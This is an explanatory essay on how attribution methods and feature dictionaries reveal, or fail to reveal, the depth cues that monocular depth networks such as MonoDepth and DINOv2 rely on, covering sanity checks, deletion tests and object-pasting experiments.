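When an attribution map highlights the road beneath a car, it means that changing the road's appearance there, in the way the method tests, would have changed the network's estimate for the car door. Several internal states would produce the same highlight. The network might encode how far down the image the car meets the road, how far away the road is at that point, or only that an object stands there.

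Attribution scores look like a picture because each score belongs to an input pixel and the researcher plots it at that pixel's position. A program that predicts house prices from floor area, age and number of rooms also has attribution scores, one for each input, but they don't form a picture of the house. The heat map would also look the same if the pixels entered the network in a random order and the first layer's weights were reordered to match. El Banani and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image led to an inference but not what information the network represented.

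### Sanity checks

An attribution map should at least depend on what the network has learned before anyone interprets it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels. Randomising the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network, produced nearly the same outlines even after they had randomised the upper layers, and these outlines resembled those from a simple edge detector, which learns nothing.

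Attribution maps are especially hard to interpret for depth, because the edges of objects are useful for estimating it. Looking at the map isn't enough to tell whether a highlighted outline around a car shows what the network relies on or just what the method draws around any object.

Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test remains in use. In the study of hand signs, randomising the classifier's final stages turned sharply localised Grad-CAM maps into almost uniform ones. This shows that Grad-CAM was not acting purely as an edge detector, but a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the tasks Adebayo and colleagues chose may also explain some of the failures they found.

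Later tests check the scores against the network's behaviour. A deletion test, as described in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), removes an image's highest-scoring patches first, and the network's confidence should fall quickly if the map is right. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores those patches first. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that these tests depend only on the order of the scores. Three patches with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 get the same result as patches with 0.9, 0.02 and 0.01, though the first map shows two important patches and the second shows one. The ranking of attribution methods can also change with the data. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), it reversed between two sets of images.

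### Moving a car up the road

Changing one cue while keeping another fixed gives more specific evidence than a heat map. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) describes the classic experiment on depth, which studied MonoDepth, a convolutional network that learned depth from pairs of photographs taken side by side from a moving car.

On a flat road, a network can find an object's distance in two ways:

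Z = fH/h and Z = fY/y.

Here f is the focal length, H is the object's real height, h is its height in the image, Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is how far below the horizon the object touches the ground. The size formula requires knowing how tall cars are, while the position formula requires a flat road and a known camera. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street photographs at one to three times their original distance, changing size and position together or separately.

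| What changed with distance | MonoDepth's estimate |
|---|---|
| Position and size | Close to the correct distance |
| Position only | Slightly too far, and more variable |
| Size only | No change |

MonoDepth therefore relied mainly on vertical position, and apparent size alone had no effect. If it doesn't fully correct for camera tilt, its distance estimates should be wrong. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a car that meets the road 50 pixels below the horizon is 1,050/50 = 21 metres away. If the camera tilts so that the whole view moves down by 10 pixels, a network that corrected fully would still estimate 21 metres. When van Dijk and de Croon simulated tilts by cropping, the horizon in MonoDepth's depth maps moved only 0.71 times as far as it should have. If the same fraction applied to the car, the network would treat it as 53 pixels below the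 horizon and estimate its distance as 19.8 metres. They did find that tilts changed the estimated distances of obstacles.

Their other edits explain the bright patch of road. MonoDepth still detected a car almost completely when only its bottom and side edges remained, but without the bottom edge it detected two thin objects where the sides had been. It missed a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road until the researchers added a dark shadow underneath, and it then detected the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors. Even a black triangle was enough to make it detect an obstacle, apparently at the distance of the triangle's lowest point.

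Van Dijk and de Croon stress that these results come from one network and one set of driving scenes. The results also depend on pasted objects, though the control in which position and size changed together worked normally.

### Newer depth networks

*Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) looked for the pixels a depth network needs instead of editing objects by hand. A second network learned to hide as much of each image as possible while keeping the depth map close to the original. Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues (2025) report in *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation* that the remaining pixels lay mostly on edges, inside some objects and around the vanishing point, where the parallel lines of a road meet. They doubt that findings from these older networks apply to current ones. One study they review found that convolutional depth networks depend more on texture and transformers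 more on shape. Another, which used pictures of cylinders, concluded that a recent transformer does use relative size.

Cirillo, Schiavella and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Depth*, compared attribution methods on two depth networks. Gradients worked well for METER, a small network designed for limited hardware, and integrated gradients for PixelFormer, a large transformer. They also tried attention rollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention weights across its layers. To judge the maps, they disturbed the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pixels, up to 10 per cent of the image each, and compared the resulting changes in depth, a and b:

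fidelity = (a − b)/(a + b).

If the high-scoring pixels change the depth map by 0.9 metres and the low-scoring ones by 0.3, the fidelity is 0.5. Changes of 9 and 3 millimetres would also give 0.5, so fidelity measures whether an attribution map ranks the right pixels highest, but not how much those pixels affect the depth map.

With both gradient methods, Cirillo and colleagues explained the average of the whole depth map, so effects in opposite directions cancel. For example, a pixel that brings a car one metre nearer and pushes an equally large piece of wall one metre back gets a score of zero. *Disentangled Latent Transformer for Interpretable Monocular Height Estimation* (2022) avoids most of this cancellation by explaining only a small window of the output at a time, though it does so for networks that estimate height.

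Fischer and colleagues likewise looked at separate parts of the output. They covered regions of 110 underwater photographs with black and measured the effect on the depth maps of Depth Anything v1 and v2, two widely used transformers. Relative to the area covered, a region's estimated depth changed most when that region itself was covered, but covering other parts of the scene changed it too. Covering the water behind a fish or a diver affected their estimated depth more than covering them affected the water's.

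They also report that many of the most influential pixels lay outside the region they influenced. One of their measures exaggerates this because it compares the most influential 10 per cent of pixels with regions of any size. If a region fills half the image and contains all those pixels, the overlap is still only a fifth of the combined area, which gives a distance of 0.8 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The distances were considerably lower when the two areas were the same size. Black squares have a further drawback, since blacking out a fish leaves a silhouette that the network can still use.

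### Cues that a network could use

The networks in these experiments learned to estimate depth, so their outputs show what they rely on. DINOv2 has no depth output, so *DepthCues* trained a small nonlinear probe for each of its six cues on 20 frozen networks. For texture, for example, the probe had to decide which of two regions on a patterned surface was nearer, and the researchers flipped the images at random so that the probe could not rely on height in the image.

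Networks that did well on the cues also tended to do well on depth. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion ranked in the top five overall, although DINOv2 was weak on texture. This correlation supports a link between cues and depth, but better networks may simply be better at both. The researchers also trained a copy of DINOv2 on the six cues and gave a linear depth probe the features of both versions. The share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth rose from 87.8 to 88.5 per cent. With random noise in place of the copy's features, it was 87.6. So cue training adds a little usable depth information. This result doesn't show that the original DINOv2 computes its depth information from those cues, and *DepthCues* claims only that networks may use them.

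### Attribution to internal features

One could object that scoring pixels is a mistake, and that scoring internal units would reveal content. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (You, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) criticises work on visual cues for this reason, and reports hidden units in depth networks that respond selectively to certain ranges of depth.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, applied the idea to DINOv2. They learned a dictionary of 32,000 features and described each token as a sum of at most eight of them, which accounted for more than 88 per cent of the variation in the tokens. If a token h is approximately the sum of features dₖ in amounts zₖ, a linear depth probe gives

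w·h + b ≈ Σₖ zₖ(w·dₖ) + b.

Each term is one feature's contribution. A feature present in the amount 2, with w·dₖ = 1.5, adds three metres to the estimate.

To find out what the 100 most important depth features respond to, Fel and colleagues altered images, for instance by blurring away shadows or keeping only fine detail. Most of the features fell into three families: those that responded to converging lines, to shadows and soft changes of light, and to abrupt changes in texture. Some had mixed responses. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found features in DINOv2 that follow edges towards vanishing points and are absent from the networks it was compared with. The texture family need not contradict DINOv2's weak result in *DepthCues*, because detecting abrupt changes in texture is different from judging how texture becomes finer along one surface.

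Scoring features comes closer to showing content than a heat map over pixels does. It can distinguish a feature for shadows from one for converging lines even when both depend on the same patch of road. But the scores only select which features to examine, and the evidence about their content comes from altering the images. Fel and colleagues calculate the scores by multiplying a feature's average amount by its effect on the probe, so a feature that adds two metres to the depth estimate for every patch would rank high without helping to tell near from far. The features that matter to the probe also need not be the ones DINOv2 uses.

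Where a feature is active can mislead readers about what it represents. Fel and colleagues describe a DINOv2 feature that, in a photograph of a rabbit, is active almost everywhere except on the rabbit, yet disappears when the rabbit is removed. A map of where the feature is active would suggest that it represents the background, but a map of the regions that must be covered to switch it off highlights the rabbit.

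### One map for different codes

Attribution methods can test whether a network relies on particular cues, and so how it computes a marker of depth, but they mostly can't show the marker's format. Two networks could return the same depths for every possible image even if one encodes depth as a single number that rises with distance and the other uses a separate entry for each distance. Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion depend only on how the output varies with the input, so they would produce identical maps for both networks. Defenders of integrated gradients regard this as a virtue. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) lists this property, called implementation invariance, as one of the method's two defining requirements.

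Grad-CAM does use internal responses, so its maps could differ between the two networks. But it adds all the responses at a position into one number, which removes the pattern that distinguishes the codes.

Scores for learned features keep more of that pattern. One feature whose contribution grows with distance would suggest code A, and several features that each switch on at a different distance would suggest code B. But the number of features depends partly on the dictionary. Fel and colleagues allow features to be combined only in positive amounts, and two features combined this way cannot cover a full circle of directions. The circular code for camera directions would therefore appear as at least three features, each active over part of the circle, even though the underlying state changes smoothly around it.
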